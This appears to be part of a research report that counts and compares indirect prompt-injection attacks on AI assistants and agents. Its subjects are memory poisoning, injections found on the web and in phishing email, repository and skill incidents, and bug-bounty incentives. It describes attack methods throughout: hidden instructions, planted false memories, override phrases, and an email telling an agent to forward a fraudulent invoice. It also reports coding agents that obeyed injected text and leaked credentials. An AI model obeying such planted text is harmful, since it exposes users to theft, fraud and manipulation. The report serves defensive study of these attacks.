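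#### Links that ask to be remembered

Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Some contained whole passages of marketing copy. Website owners can add the buttons with a free software package without knowing how the technique works.

Microsoft calls this memory poisoning, although the instruction enters through the link. It notes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, so some of the 50 prompts may not have altered any memory.

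#### Web pages and email in later disclosures

Researchers have repeatedly found that instructions in ordinary web content can reach an assistant's memory. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that instructions in comments on popular sites could pass through SearchGPT to ChatGPT, where they could plant new memories or leak existing ones. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (August 2026) reports that a web page could write to Microsoft Copilot's permanent memory when the user asked for a summary. Changing the password or signing out of every session didn't remove the planted memory.

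In July 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, published an attack on personal agents such as OpenClaw, which keep long-term notes and can check a user's email on a schedule. The attacker sends one email and gets no feedback. An attempt succeeds only if all three of these factors equal 1:

success = I_inject × I_stealth × I_effective

Each attempt gets three scores of 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the agent saves the false memory, the second if its visible reply doesn't reveal the attack, and the third if the memory changes its behaviour in a later session. If any score is 0, the attempt fails.

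The researchers trained a model to write such emails by having it practise on a simulated agent. Its emails succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases (87.5%) on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. The training favoured notes saved in files that the agent loads every time. A note in storage that the agent searches only when doing so seems relevant earned a fifth as much, because the agent might never retrieve it.

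These rates apply to false memories already known to work. Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 candidate cases, placed each memory directly in OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that produced the intended harm. Untested false memories would probably succeed less often, particularly on that system. The researchers placed the memories directly as part of preparing the test, so the surface of the attack is email.

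### The two counts for memory

| Attack | Entry surface | What the assistant stored | When it stored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware | Web page | An order to send out conversations | While reading the page |
| ZombAI | Web page, or repository content by the original post | An order to fetch new instructions | While reading the issue |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Document | A rule for displaying passwords | After the user's next reply |
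| ElizaOS | Chat | The attacker's whole message | After answering its last line |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | Link | A note favouring a company | After the user's click, if at all |
| CoSnitch | Web page | The attacker's instructions | While summarising the page |
| Attack on OpenClaw | Email | A false fact or preference | While processing the inbox |

None of the seven attacks has memory in the second column. The 32 indirect cases from Brodt and colleagues give the same result, but the total for any use of memory depends on what a coder accepts as memory:

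| Rule | Cases out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The instruction first entered through memory | 0 |
| The assistant saved the instruction in its memory | 4 |
| The instruction returns in later sessions whatever the user asks | 6 |
| The same, plus instructions that return when a search retrieves them | 15 |

The four exploits are SpAIware, ZombAI, the Windsurf version of SpAIware and ZombieAgent. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* confirms ZombieAgent's effect on ChatGPT's long-term memory. The third row adds CurXecute and the GitHub Copilot attack, bringing the count to six. In the Copilot case, the lasting change was to a settings file, so a count of four fits the definition of memory better.

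The last row is far too broad for this purpose because it would make any stored document an assistant can search count as memory. It includes EchoLeak, for example, whose email stays in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it again.

*ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, a proposed update to OWASP's tracker, labels five of its ten visible entries "Memory & Context Poisoning". The five include EchoLeak and the GitHub MCP attack, but only the ElizaOS entry describes an agent's stored memory.

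Counting the six cases under memory instead of their entry surfaces would tie memory with web pages at six each, the most of any surface. Moving only the four would tie memory with repository content at four each, behind web pages at six.

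## Injections found in actual use

Nearly all the exploits in the count are demonstrations, so they show what researchers could make work. The nearest check is to compare them with injections that other people have planted. Several groups have searched for these on the public web and in email. For repositories, packages and skills, the evidence is a handful of incidents.

A planted instruction proves only that someone attempted an injection. Most of the searches below have little or no information about whether an AI system read or followed the instructions.

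### The public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Soheil Khodayari and colleagues, describes the search with the best-documented method. They searched about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases, including many variations on the order to ignore earlier instructions. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers and devices.

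The same phrases appear in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches into groups, inspected samples, and then checked the unclear matches one by one.

| Source | Matches | Confirmed injections | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 99% |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 100% |
| Total | 31,206 | 15,387 | 49% |

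The researchers call injection "widespread", but the Common Crawl cases were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million.

HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page and browsers don't display, held 7,887 of the 15,387 injections (51%). The reviewers accepted every header match by rule, because the matched phrases don't belong in a standard header. The share depends heavily on the source, at about 45% for Common Crawl and 75% for Censys and Shodan. A count by surface would put header injections under web pages, although an assistant that receives only a page's text would never read them.

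54 templates account for 95% of the injections in the collection. One of them, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. Those 1,018 hosts may therefore have copied the same server configuration.

#### What the web injections were for

| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
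| Keeping personal or copyrighted material out of AI use | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than the total because one injection can have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and the protection of material as defensive, but at least 1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042 = 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts must appear in both rows. On most of the "offensive" hosts, the nonsense is probably there to drive off scrapers, programs that collect web content in bulk.

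Attempts to steal data are very rare. Nine of the 13 cases are instructions to reveal a model's system prompt, and four are instructions to reveal other secrets. Another 157 injections, which the table includes under disruption, contain commands for actions such as deleting a database.

Site operators wrote 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Another 18% were in material that other people had placed on a site, such as job advertisements, and only 2% were in comments and similar posts. Common Crawl includes little social media, so it probably understates the number of injections in comments. In the disclosed web exploits, by contrast, researchers attacked Comet and ChatGPT Atlas through comments, since an attacker rarely owns the site a victim is reading.

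#### Whether models followed them

The researchers also tested 100 distinct injections from the collection on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models followed the injection in 81 of them (1.6%).

| Format of the page | Injection followed | Model failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
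| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models were the most vulnerable and followed 8% of the injections in plain text. The closed-source models followed injections in five of 800 trials. Models followed injections most often in plain text, probably because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden on the page. The rates for page code and raw responses were low partly because some pages were too long for the model. In six trials, a model warned about the injection but still obeyed it.

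The researchers removed duplicate prompts before drawing the sample, so an injection repeated word for word on a thousand pages counted the same as one used once. The 1.6% is therefore not the success rate of a typical planted page. Success meant only that the summary changed, for example by switching to German. The models had no tools, so the trials can't show how often an agent would have sent an email or made a payment.

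#### What the search missed

Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound. Their search left out most pages behind a login, text in images, and sites that show an injection only to AI agents. It could also miss injections in other languages or with unfamiliar wording.

The search's reliance on stock phrases matters most when its results are compared with disclosed exploits. The EchoLeak email addressed a human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the search could easily miss a web page written the same way. The researchers also report that 99% of the injections try to replace the model's task. That share is high partly because many of the search phrases were orders to do this.

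Many of the injections are old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. This figure doesn't measure how long injections usually last, because the sample excludes any that sites removed before October 2025.

#### Google and Forcepoint

Google scanned several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place in the document, and then had people review the results. Most of what it found fell into these groups:

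- pranks, such as changing an assistant's tone
- guidance for AI summaries
- attempts to make assistants recommend a business
- deterrents, including a link to a page that never finishes loading
- a small number of attempts to steal data
- commands to delete the files on a user's computer.

The data theft example Google describes was a website author's experiment. Google found few advanced attacks and no sign that attackers were using researchers' published methods for stealing data at scale.

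Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google published no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also didn't say whether it had adjusted for the different sizes of the snapshots.

In its headings, Google applies "malicious" only to data theft and destruction. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* also lists search manipulation and deterrents under malicious intent, so its readers could think the 32% rise covers a much larger group of injections. The article also reports that the security company Forcepoint found both harmless and malicious injections in a search of its own.

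#### Unit 42 and Zscaler

In a March 2026 report, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published 12 cases of prompt injection from the company's web data. The report also covers an attack that Unit 42 first reported in December 2025. A page with a scam advertisement for "military" glasses contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement, hidden in different ways in case a filter caught some of them. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against an ad-review system in actual use.

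The most common aim in Unit 42's data was irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it scanned or how many injections these shares are based on. It also rates severity by intent, so a hidden comment that instructs an AI system to delete its database is rated "critical" even if no system would obey it.

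Some of the cases involve money. One hidden comment contains an instruction to pay $5,000 through PayPal, and another page is written to make an agent donate. A third is written to make an agent buy running shoes, but its text refers to a test, so someone may have built it as an experiment. An attack counts as actual use only if the person behind it wasn't testing a flaw, and the web page alone often doesn't show whether they were.

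Unit 42 found less concealment than Khodayari and colleagues did. Visible text accounts for 37.8% of the delivery methods in Unit 42's data. In Khodayari and colleagues' larger survey, only 236 (8%) of the 2,939 injections that the researchers could still find in the displayable part of a page were visible. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the web as a whole, since the two groups collected pages and chose search terms differently.

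In July 2026 the security company Zscaler reported sites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack. The survey's table has no row for theft through payments, so its 13 cases of data theft are not a count of every attempted theft.

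### Phishing emails

Most of the hidden text that the email security company Sublime Security finds is meant to fool filters, and much of it contains no instructions. Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the company, describe a cloud storage scam containing text from an Adidas newsletter in size-zero font, and a health insurance scam containing a hidden passage from a romance novel. The attackers hoped that software would judge the whole message by its harmless part.

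Sublime Security calls this indirect prompt injection. Under the definitions used here it isn't injection, because the text doesn't tell a model to do anything. The choice of definition could greatly change a count. Bertiger and Wescott put the kind of injection seen in headlines at "less than 1%" but don't say of what. IT Brew reports that Wescott had seen "a few dozen" distinct cases of the hidden-text tactic in one week and didn't see any succeed.

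Hidden characters aren't proof of injection either. Microsoft (2026) found a large phishing campaign that used the invisible characters known from prompt injection research. The attacker had put them inside words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise the words. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) describes more than a million retail-themed phishing emails that also used hidden text to get past filters.

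A fake Booking.com invoice emailed on September 6, 2025 contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify the message as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. The attacker was trying to fool the security scanner, not to obtain the contents of a mailbox.

*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that is harder to classify. Below the lure, the email contained a passage that looked like data about browser tabs, followed by sentences in the voice of an AI assistant. Scholten and Filar believe the attacker wanted a scanner to treat the passage as its own reasoning. That could work, since Ye and colleagues found that models infer the role of a text largely from its style. But the attacker may instead have written the email with a browser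 assistant and pasted in some of its background text by mistake.

In another case of uncertain intent, TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* quotes a researcher who thought a phishing email strongly suggested an injection attempt but couldn't rule out that the text was meaningless filler or a false flag.

#### Two campaigns from October 2026

On October 7, the email security company Barracuda described a phishing email aimed at both a person and that person's AI assistant. According to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026), the email had a password-protected attachment, which many security tools can't open. If the recipient ignored the message, hidden instructions could make the assistant present it as legitimate or urgent in a summary. The sender and recipient addresses were the same, and the message came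 from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation.

Barracuda didn't report how widespread the campaign was. It described other examples as real, including an invoice email written to insert a false change of payment details into an AI summary. Its examples also included a CV with instructions for a screening tool to give the applicant full marks, and web documentation that could make a coding assistant insert password-stealing code, both of which would belong to other surfaces.

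Sublime Security saw the second campaign on October 22 and published its report four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invoices for about $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers in the name of their company's founder or chief executive. The email contained a hidden instruction for an AI agent to forward the message and its PDF, unchanged, to what looked like the company's accounts payable address.

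Forwarding an invoice from the controller's mailbox could make it look more credible to the person or software that pays it. The attacker wasn't trying to take data out. Vendors have used a rule against sending data to outside addresses against several disclosed exploits, but it wouldn't stop this one because the receiving address was at the target company.

Sublime Security tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it. Trent reports no case in which an agent forwarded the invoice.

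Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* uses "direct" and "indirect" differently from this report, which could confuse someone coding these cases. It calls an attack "direct" if it tries to make an agent act and "indirect" if it tries to change a security verdict. The invoice campaign is therefore direct by that definition and indirect by the one used here.

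| Email | Hidden text | Intended reader | Injection by the definitions used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Booking.com invoice | An order to classify the email as benign | Security scanner | Yes |
| Cloud storage and health insurance scams | A newsletter and a novel | Filter | No |
| Campaign with browser data | Text in an assistant's voice | Probably a security scanner | Doubtful |
| Barracuda's campaign | Instructions affecting a summary | Email assistant | Yes |
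| Invoice fraud | An order to forward the email | Email agent | Yes |

### Repositories, packages and skills

An attack on a software project is a prompt injection only if it depended on a model following text the attacker planted. Attacks on software projects often involve AI in other ways, such as when the attacker uses an agent to carry out the attack or malware searches the victim's computer for AI tools.

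#### Amazon Q and Trivy

In July 2025 an outsider got a prompt into a released version of the Amazon Q extension for VS Code, instructing the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon reported that a syntax error had kept it from running. The attacker clearly wrote an instruction for a model, but the extension's own code was supposed to pass it to the agent. As with the tampered Trivy extension, it is therefore doubtful whether this case counts as a prompt injection. If it does, it also belongs under "other".

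#### hackerbot-claw

In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw attacked the build pipelines of several public GitHub projects. The account described itself as an autonomous agent running on a Claude model. Most of its attacks did not need prompt injection because they hid ordinary commands in places such as branch names, and the pipelines executed them. In one project, it did attempt prompt injection, by replacing the repository file that held an AI code reviewer's standing instructions. The reviewer detected the attempt and refused to follow the new instructions.

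Coding the whole campaign as prompt injection because an AI agent carried it out would turn one failed attempt into several successful attacks.

#### The Cline package

Also in February 2026, someone used a stolen credential to publish a version of the coding assistant Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. The package contained an ordinary installation command and no injection. Adnan Khan, who had disclosed the Clinejection attack shortly before, reported that someone had copied his test and used it against Cline. If that is how the attacker got the credential, the attack began with an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, which a coder who looked only at the package would miss. It would also be a rare case of an injection that led to real harm.

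#### Malicious skills

The security firm Koi reported 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw, in early 2026. Most listed a fake requirement that led to malware. This was prompt injection if the agent followed the setup steps itself, but ordinary deception if a user read the requirement and installed the malware. The same file could do either, so the files alone are not enough to count the injections among the 341.

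### How these compare with the disclosed exploits

| Surface | Disclosed exploits | Found in use |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Stolen data, hijacked accounts, malware | Mostly nonsense and deterrents from site operators, with some promotion and a few attempts at theft |
| Email | Stolen mail and files | Attempts to fool scanners, influence summaries or forward an invoice |
| Document | Stolen data and false memories | CVs that ask for a high rating |
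| Link | Stolen data and false answers | Companies asking assistants to remember or recommend them |
| Repository content | Stolen secrets and remote control | One failed attempt on a code reviewer, and probably the theft from Cline |
| Skill | Stolen files | Skills that lead to malware, not all of them by injection |
| Calendar, chat, tool description | Stolen data and operated devices | No case in these sources |

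Web pages hold by far the most injections in use, and they are also the most common single surface among the disclosed exploits. This match means little because the two groups contain different kinds of injections. A site owner who tells scrapers to produce random numbers, for example, is not trying to steal anyone's email. A count of attacks in use that included only attempts to steal data or money or to take over a computer would exclude nearly all of the 15,387 web injections.

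None of the searches covered calendars, chat or tool descriptions, so the empty row for them isn't evidence that attackers don't use them. Calendar invitations and chat messages are usually private, so a crawl of the public web can't collect them. An email security company might record a malicious invitation only as an email.

#### Why the totals can't be added or ranked

| Observer | What it monitored | What it reported | What it would largely miss |
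|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one web crawl, plus two search engines | Injections, pages and hosts | Logged-in sites, images, unfamiliar wording |
| Google | Several web crawls | Types of injection and a percentage change | Most social media, uncommon wording |
| Unit 42 | Web data collected by its company | 12 cases and shares of an unstated total | Email and private files |
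| Sublime Security and Barracuda | Email | Campaigns and examples | Web pages, repositories, private chats |
| Koi | One skill marketplace | Malicious skills | Skills published elsewhere |

Each observer finds injections on the surface it monitors. An email security company will report email attacks even if web attacks are far more common, and a web crawl won't find injections in private email. Many of the companies that report injections also sell protection against them, which gives them a reason to publish striking cases.

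Adding the totals would count some injections twice, because Khodayari and colleagues searched the same archive as Google, in months close together, and many injections stay online for more than a year. The totals are also in different units. One email campaign may consist of thousands of messages, and one web server setting can put the same sentence on every page of a site.

Ranking the surfaces by rate would require knowing how much of each kind of content the observers checked. The web survey covered 1.2 billion addresses, but the accounts of the October email campaigns don't include the number of emails the companies scanned. Even with both numbers, a rate per page and a rate per email wouldn't be comparable, because an assistant might read every email its user receives but only a tiny fraction of the web. The experiments on retrieval showed that a planted page may never reach a model.

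A company that runs an AI assistant is better placed to make the comparison. It could report how many emails, web pages, documents and calendar entries its assistant read for the same users over the same month, and how many of each contained an injection.

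## What the count says about attackers' preferences

Even if most disclosed exploits use one surface, attackers may not prefer it. An attacker prefers one surface to another if they would choose it when both could serve the same goal, and many attackers have no such choice. A job applicant hides an instruction in a CV because the recruiter asks for a CV, and a site owner who wants to drive off scrapers can only write on the site.

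### The case for the inference

Researchers and attackers both want a surface that is easy to write to and that leads to a model with access to something valuable. If researchers try several surfaces and keep succeeding with one, attackers would probably succeed with it too.

Attackers can also copy what researchers publish, as Adnan Khan reported someone did with the test behind Clinejection. A disclosed exploit also shows that the attack is feasible.

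These are good reasons to believe that attackers can use a surface, and that some of them will learn how. Whether they prefer it also depends on their constraints and aims, which differ from a researcher's. A researcher can attack a test account and needs only one success to publish, while an attacker has to reach a stranger, get something of value and avoid being caught. Ordinary phishing may do that more easily than any injection.

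The inference also assumes that the count reflects how exploitable each surface is, and that assumption is easier to examine.

### Effort, yield and publication

The expected number of disclosed exploits for a surface s is the product of three quantities:

D_s = R_s × y_s × p_s

R_s is the research effort spent on the surface, for example in days of testing. The yield, y_s, is the number of exploits researchers find per day of testing. The last factor, p_s, is the chance that a discovered exploit becomes public.

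In an invented example, researchers spend three times as long on email as on calendar invitations. The two are equally exploitable, but the people who find calendar exploits publish fewer of them.

| | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Days of testing | 300 | 100 |
| Exploits found per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exploits found | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of publication | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Disclosed exploits | 24 | 3 |

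The count for email is eight times as high as for the other surface, although a day of testing is equally likely to succeed on either. Email receives three times as much testing, and 80% of the exploits found there are published, compared with 30% for the other surface, so the ratio of the counts is 3 × 0.8 / 0.3 = 8.

The gaps in the main count are much smaller than that. Web pages lead repository content by eight cases to five, a ratio of 1.6. If researchers spent 30% more time on web pages than on repositories, and published 80% of what they found on web pages but only 65% of what they found in repositories, those differences alone would produce the ratio.

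The formula is a simplification, because the three factors affect one another. Researchers tend to return to surfaces where they have succeeded, so effort is some evidence of exploitability. But they also follow rewards, new products and whatever they already know how to test. Yield probably falls as researchers run out of easy exploits to find, which can make a heavily tested surface look more resistant than a neglected one.

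Even if we knew all three factors exactly, we could only work out which surface is easiest to exploit, not what attackers do.

### The count without one researcher

Nobody has published how many hours researchers spend on each surface. A rough substitute is to remove the most prolific researcher's cases and see whether the ranking of surfaces changes. In the collection by Brodt and colleagues, Johann Rehberger has the most cases, with 12. One of them, an attack on DeepSeek, is a direct injection, so 11 of the 32 indirect cases are his.

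| | All 32 indirect cases | Without Rehberger's 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Web page, single surface | 8 | 2 |
| Repository content, single surface | 5 | 3 |
| Email, single surface | 3 | 2 |
| Web pages and links | 12 | 5 |
| Workplace content | 12 | 11 |
| Developer content | 9 | 6 |
| Developer content before 2025 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 6 |
| Developer content from 2025 | 9 of 21 | 6 of 15 |

Web pages fall from eight cases to two. The remaining two are the attack on Bing Chat by Greshake and colleagues and the Guardian's test of ChatGPT Search. Removing 11 cases at random would leave about five web page cases on average. Repository content becomes the most common single surface, but its three cases are too few for the lead to mean much.

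The change is larger for the groups. Workplace content ties with web pages and links in the full count, but leads 11 to 5 without Rehberger's cases. No other researcher or company accounts for more than three of the 36 cases, so removing anyone else's would change much less.

The test shows that the high count for web pages depends on the choices of one researcher, Rehberger. It doesn't show that the web cases are invalid or that nobody else would have found them. At least one other researcher independently reported the GitHub Copilot flaw, for example. Rehberger may also be unusually good at finding exploits, and the test can't separate that skill from the effort he put in.

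Without Rehberger's cases, developer content still rises from none of the cases before 2025 to 40% of the later ones, compared with 43% when his cases are included.

The count for workplace content barely changes when one researcher's cases are removed, but it may still reflect where the security industry is looking. Of the 11 remaining cases, eight come from security companies (two each from Aim, Noma and PromptArmor, and one each from Zenity and Radware) and three come from research papers. Companies that sell security to businesses have an obvious reason to test the software businesses use.

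### Yield and the cost of testing

A surface may have a high yield only because it is convenient to test. A researcher can put up a web page, point an assistant at it and edit the text until the attack works. Office assistants take more preparation. Microsoft's bounty rules for Microsoft 365 Copilot require researchers to test with a work or school account, and a realistic test also needs mail and files for the assistant to search. Attackers don't need the same preparation, since the victim already has a mailbox.

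Sometimes the injection surface matters little to the exploit. Security researcher Aonan Guan used one injection pattern against three coding agents on GitHub, and argued that it would also work against agents that read Slack, Jira or email. "The injection surface changes, but the pattern is the same," Guan told SecurityWeek. If that is right, these cases involved GitHub because Guan tested agents there.

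The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable. Attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. When nearly every product fails against a persistent tester, the number of exploits depends mainly on how many products people test.

Low yields are no easier to interpret, because a surface can look safe when nobody has tried the right kind of instruction on it. Chang and colleagues compared nine benchmarks (standard sets of test attacks) by nine properties of an injection, such as whether it is hidden or waits for a condition. Most of the benchmarks covered only a small part of the possible range, and even all nine combined had no test for 13% of the possible pairings of categories. When the researchers generated variants of 40 office tasks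 from one benchmark, some attacks succeeded that had not succeeded in the original cases.

### What bounty programmes pay for

A bounty programme gives researchers a reason to choose one product over another. Its rules also determine which reports the vendor treats as security flaws, and this can affect which exploits are published.

Google's separate bug bounty programme for AI flaws, opened in October 2025, covers a prompt injection if it causes one of the harms the programme lists. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive data. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two of Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other is an injection that summarises someone's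 email and sends the summary to the attacker. Other prompt injections are out of scope, as are jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety training.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* makes a similar distinction. It covers the consumer version of Copilot, pays $250 to $30,000, and usually pays nothing for an injection that affects only the attacker or reveals the system prompt.

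OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn similar distinctions in individual cases, such as Rehberger's planted memories in ChatGPT and Zenity's attack on Claude for Chrome. Anthropic's bounty programme also handles flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in model safety, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*.

#### How the rules could favour some surfaces

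The rules from Google and Microsoft are about products and harms, and don't rank surfaces. They can still favour some surfaces indirectly.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google pays the most for flaws in its flagship products, which include Gmail, Drive and Calendar. Reporting an attack that changes a victim's data can earn up to $20,000 in that tier, before any bonus for the quality of the report, and up to $15,000 in the next tier, which includes the coding agent Jules. A researcher who expects equal success in both tiers has a reason to start with the products that read email and invitations. The top reward for an attack that steals data is $15,000 in both tiers, so the incentive also depends on the type of harm.

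Microsoft typically doesn't pay for attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions". An email that the victim never opens should easily qualify for payment under that rule, but an attack in which the victim uploads a stranger's document and then answers a question about it might not. Microsoft also usually pays nothing for reports of types of flaw it is already working to fix broadly, so there may be less money in finding further exploits on a surface once it is known to be weak.

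Microsoft's programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot was narrower. It ran from February 17 to March 18, 2026, and only participants in a live hacking event could earn its rewards. It excluded flaws that Microsoft addressed by changing only the documentation, and flaws in badly designed agents that users had made. Microsoft paid a bonus for serious prompt injection reports at one of its hacking events, so an increase in reports after such an event could reflect the bonus.

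Bounty rules also changed during the years the count covers. Microsoft launched its Copilot programme in October 2023, raised the rewards in November 2024 and began paying for moderate flaws in February 2025. It later extended its bounties to all its products, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. The same exploit could therefore earn nothing one year and thousands of dollars the next.

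Researchers sometimes publish attacks after vendors reject their reports, as PromptArmor and Zenity both did. A rejected report earns no payment, but the researcher may also have less reason to delay publication, so it isn't clear whether strict rules lead to fewer published exploits or more.

#### Reports that stay private

Google's figures suggest that public lists could be missing a lot. In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received more than 150 reports, and one in six led to what it called key improvements. A live hacking event brought in another 35. In April 2025 an event in Tokyo produced more than 70, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is about twice the number of cases in the whole collection by Brodt and colleagues, only two of which list a Google product as the target.

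Not all the reports describe prompt injections, and some may be duplicates or mistakes, so they don't give a publication rate. For the event with 35 reports, Google names two public write-ups (about 6%), but only as examples.

Payouts are also a poor measure of effort. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts Google's total for AI flaws at $890,000, roughly double the $430,000 Google had reported in October 2025. But payouts for the first year and the two events, all before October, already exceed $540,000, more than that reported total. Google may have counted some of the rewards under other programmes. Even consistent totals wouldn't show how much Google paid for flaws in each surface.

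### Paid flaws without a CVE

Guan's attacks on the three coding agents show how a vendor can accept a flaw, pay for it and still leave no official public record. All three agents run inside GitHub's automation system, where they read text that outsiders can write:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review followed an instruction in the title of a pull request and posted stolen credentials in a comment.
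- Google's Gemini CLI Action followed an instruction in an issue that posed as trusted content, and published its own access key.
- GitHub's Copilot Agent followed an instruction hidden in an issue once a developer had assigned the issue to it.

Anthropic paid $100 and rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10. GitHub paid $500, after first replying that the flaw was a known issue it could not reproduce. The Next Web describes Google's payment as undisclosed, but SecurityWeek reports it as $1,337.

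The Next Web reports that none of the three companies assigned a CVE or published an advisory. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* supports this, stating that neither the US government's National Vulnerability Database nor GitHub's advisory list had an entry at the time of publication. Vulnerability scanners rely on such entries, so a company running an old version of one of these agents might never learn of the flaw.

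The attacks are public because Guan published them. A count of CVEs would include none of them, and a count of reports would include one to three, depending on whether the three products share a row. The main count leaves them out, but adding three rows would raise repository content from five cases to eight, so one researcher's decision to publish could tie it with web pages, the most common surface.

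Some attacks through repositories do get a CVE. The Next Web mentions three for flaws in Anthropic's Git MCP server that let attackers insert backdoors through the repositories it processed. The surface and the vendor were the same as for Claude Code Security Review. The chance of an official record seems to depend on the product and the type of flaw, so no single value of p_s would fit every exploit on a surface.

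### The missing denominator

A count of exploits can't be turned into a rate without a denominator, and the right denominator depends on the question.

| Question | What to divide by |
|---|---|
| How exploitable is the surface? | Days of testing, or the number of products tested |
| How risky is it for a user? | The number of items of that kind that assistants read |
| Do attackers prefer it? | The number of attackers who could have chosen it |

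A user's risk depends on how common injections are in the material an assistant reads. Suppose assistants read 10 million emails and 100,000 repository issues, and attackers have planted 20 injections in each set. The counts are equal, but the rate is 2 per million for emails and 200 per million for issues, so an assistant is a hundred times as likely to encounter an injection when it reads an issue as when it reads an email.

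That rate still wouldn't reveal a preference. An attacker might choose email because assistants read so much of it, yet the rate would look low because the surface is so large. The third denominator deals with this, but it would require knowing which options each attacker had considered. Investigators might learn that from a seized computer or a criminal forum, but not from the planted text.

There seems to be no public count of agent sessions by surface. OWASP's list of 53 agentic projects doesn't record how often each one reads an email or an issue. The web surveys in the previous section counted archived pages, not pages that assistants had read.

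User numbers would be easier to obtain, but they are a weak substitute for the amount of outside text each product reads. Two products with a million users each could differ widely in that amount, because someone who uses an office assistant to draft letters may never ask it to read the inbox.

### Attack competitions

Competitions record failed attacks, which disclosures leave out. The organisers know how many attacks people submitted and how many worked, so they can calculate a success rate under known conditions.

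In a contest, the organisers choose where attackers can place their instructions. All 208,095 distinct attacks in LLMail-Inject arrived by email because the contest allowed nothing else, so the total isn't evidence that attackers prefer email. Another contest, the indirect injection arena, spans 41 scenarios, but its organisers set those as well.

Success rates from separate contests can't rank the surfaces either, because the contests differ in their models, defences and tasks. A fair comparison would have to put the same instruction in an email, a web page and an issue, and give the same agent equivalent requests. Chang and colleagues' case generator similarly starts from an existing case and changes selected properties. A test like this could estimate how exploitable each surface is, without the distortions of effort and publication.

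A contest could measure preferences only if it let entrants choose the surface. It could give each entrant a fixed budget and charge realistic prices for a domain name, a list of email addresses or an established GitHub account. The entrants would still be competing for a prize, with no risk of arrest and nothing to steal, so their choices might not match those of criminals.

### Which claims the count can carry

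| Claim | Does the count support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' instructions can work from many kinds of content | Yes | Eleven surfaces have at least one published demonstration |
| Developer content became more common among published exploits from 2025 | Yes, for this collection | The rise remains without Rehberger's cases and under every recount |
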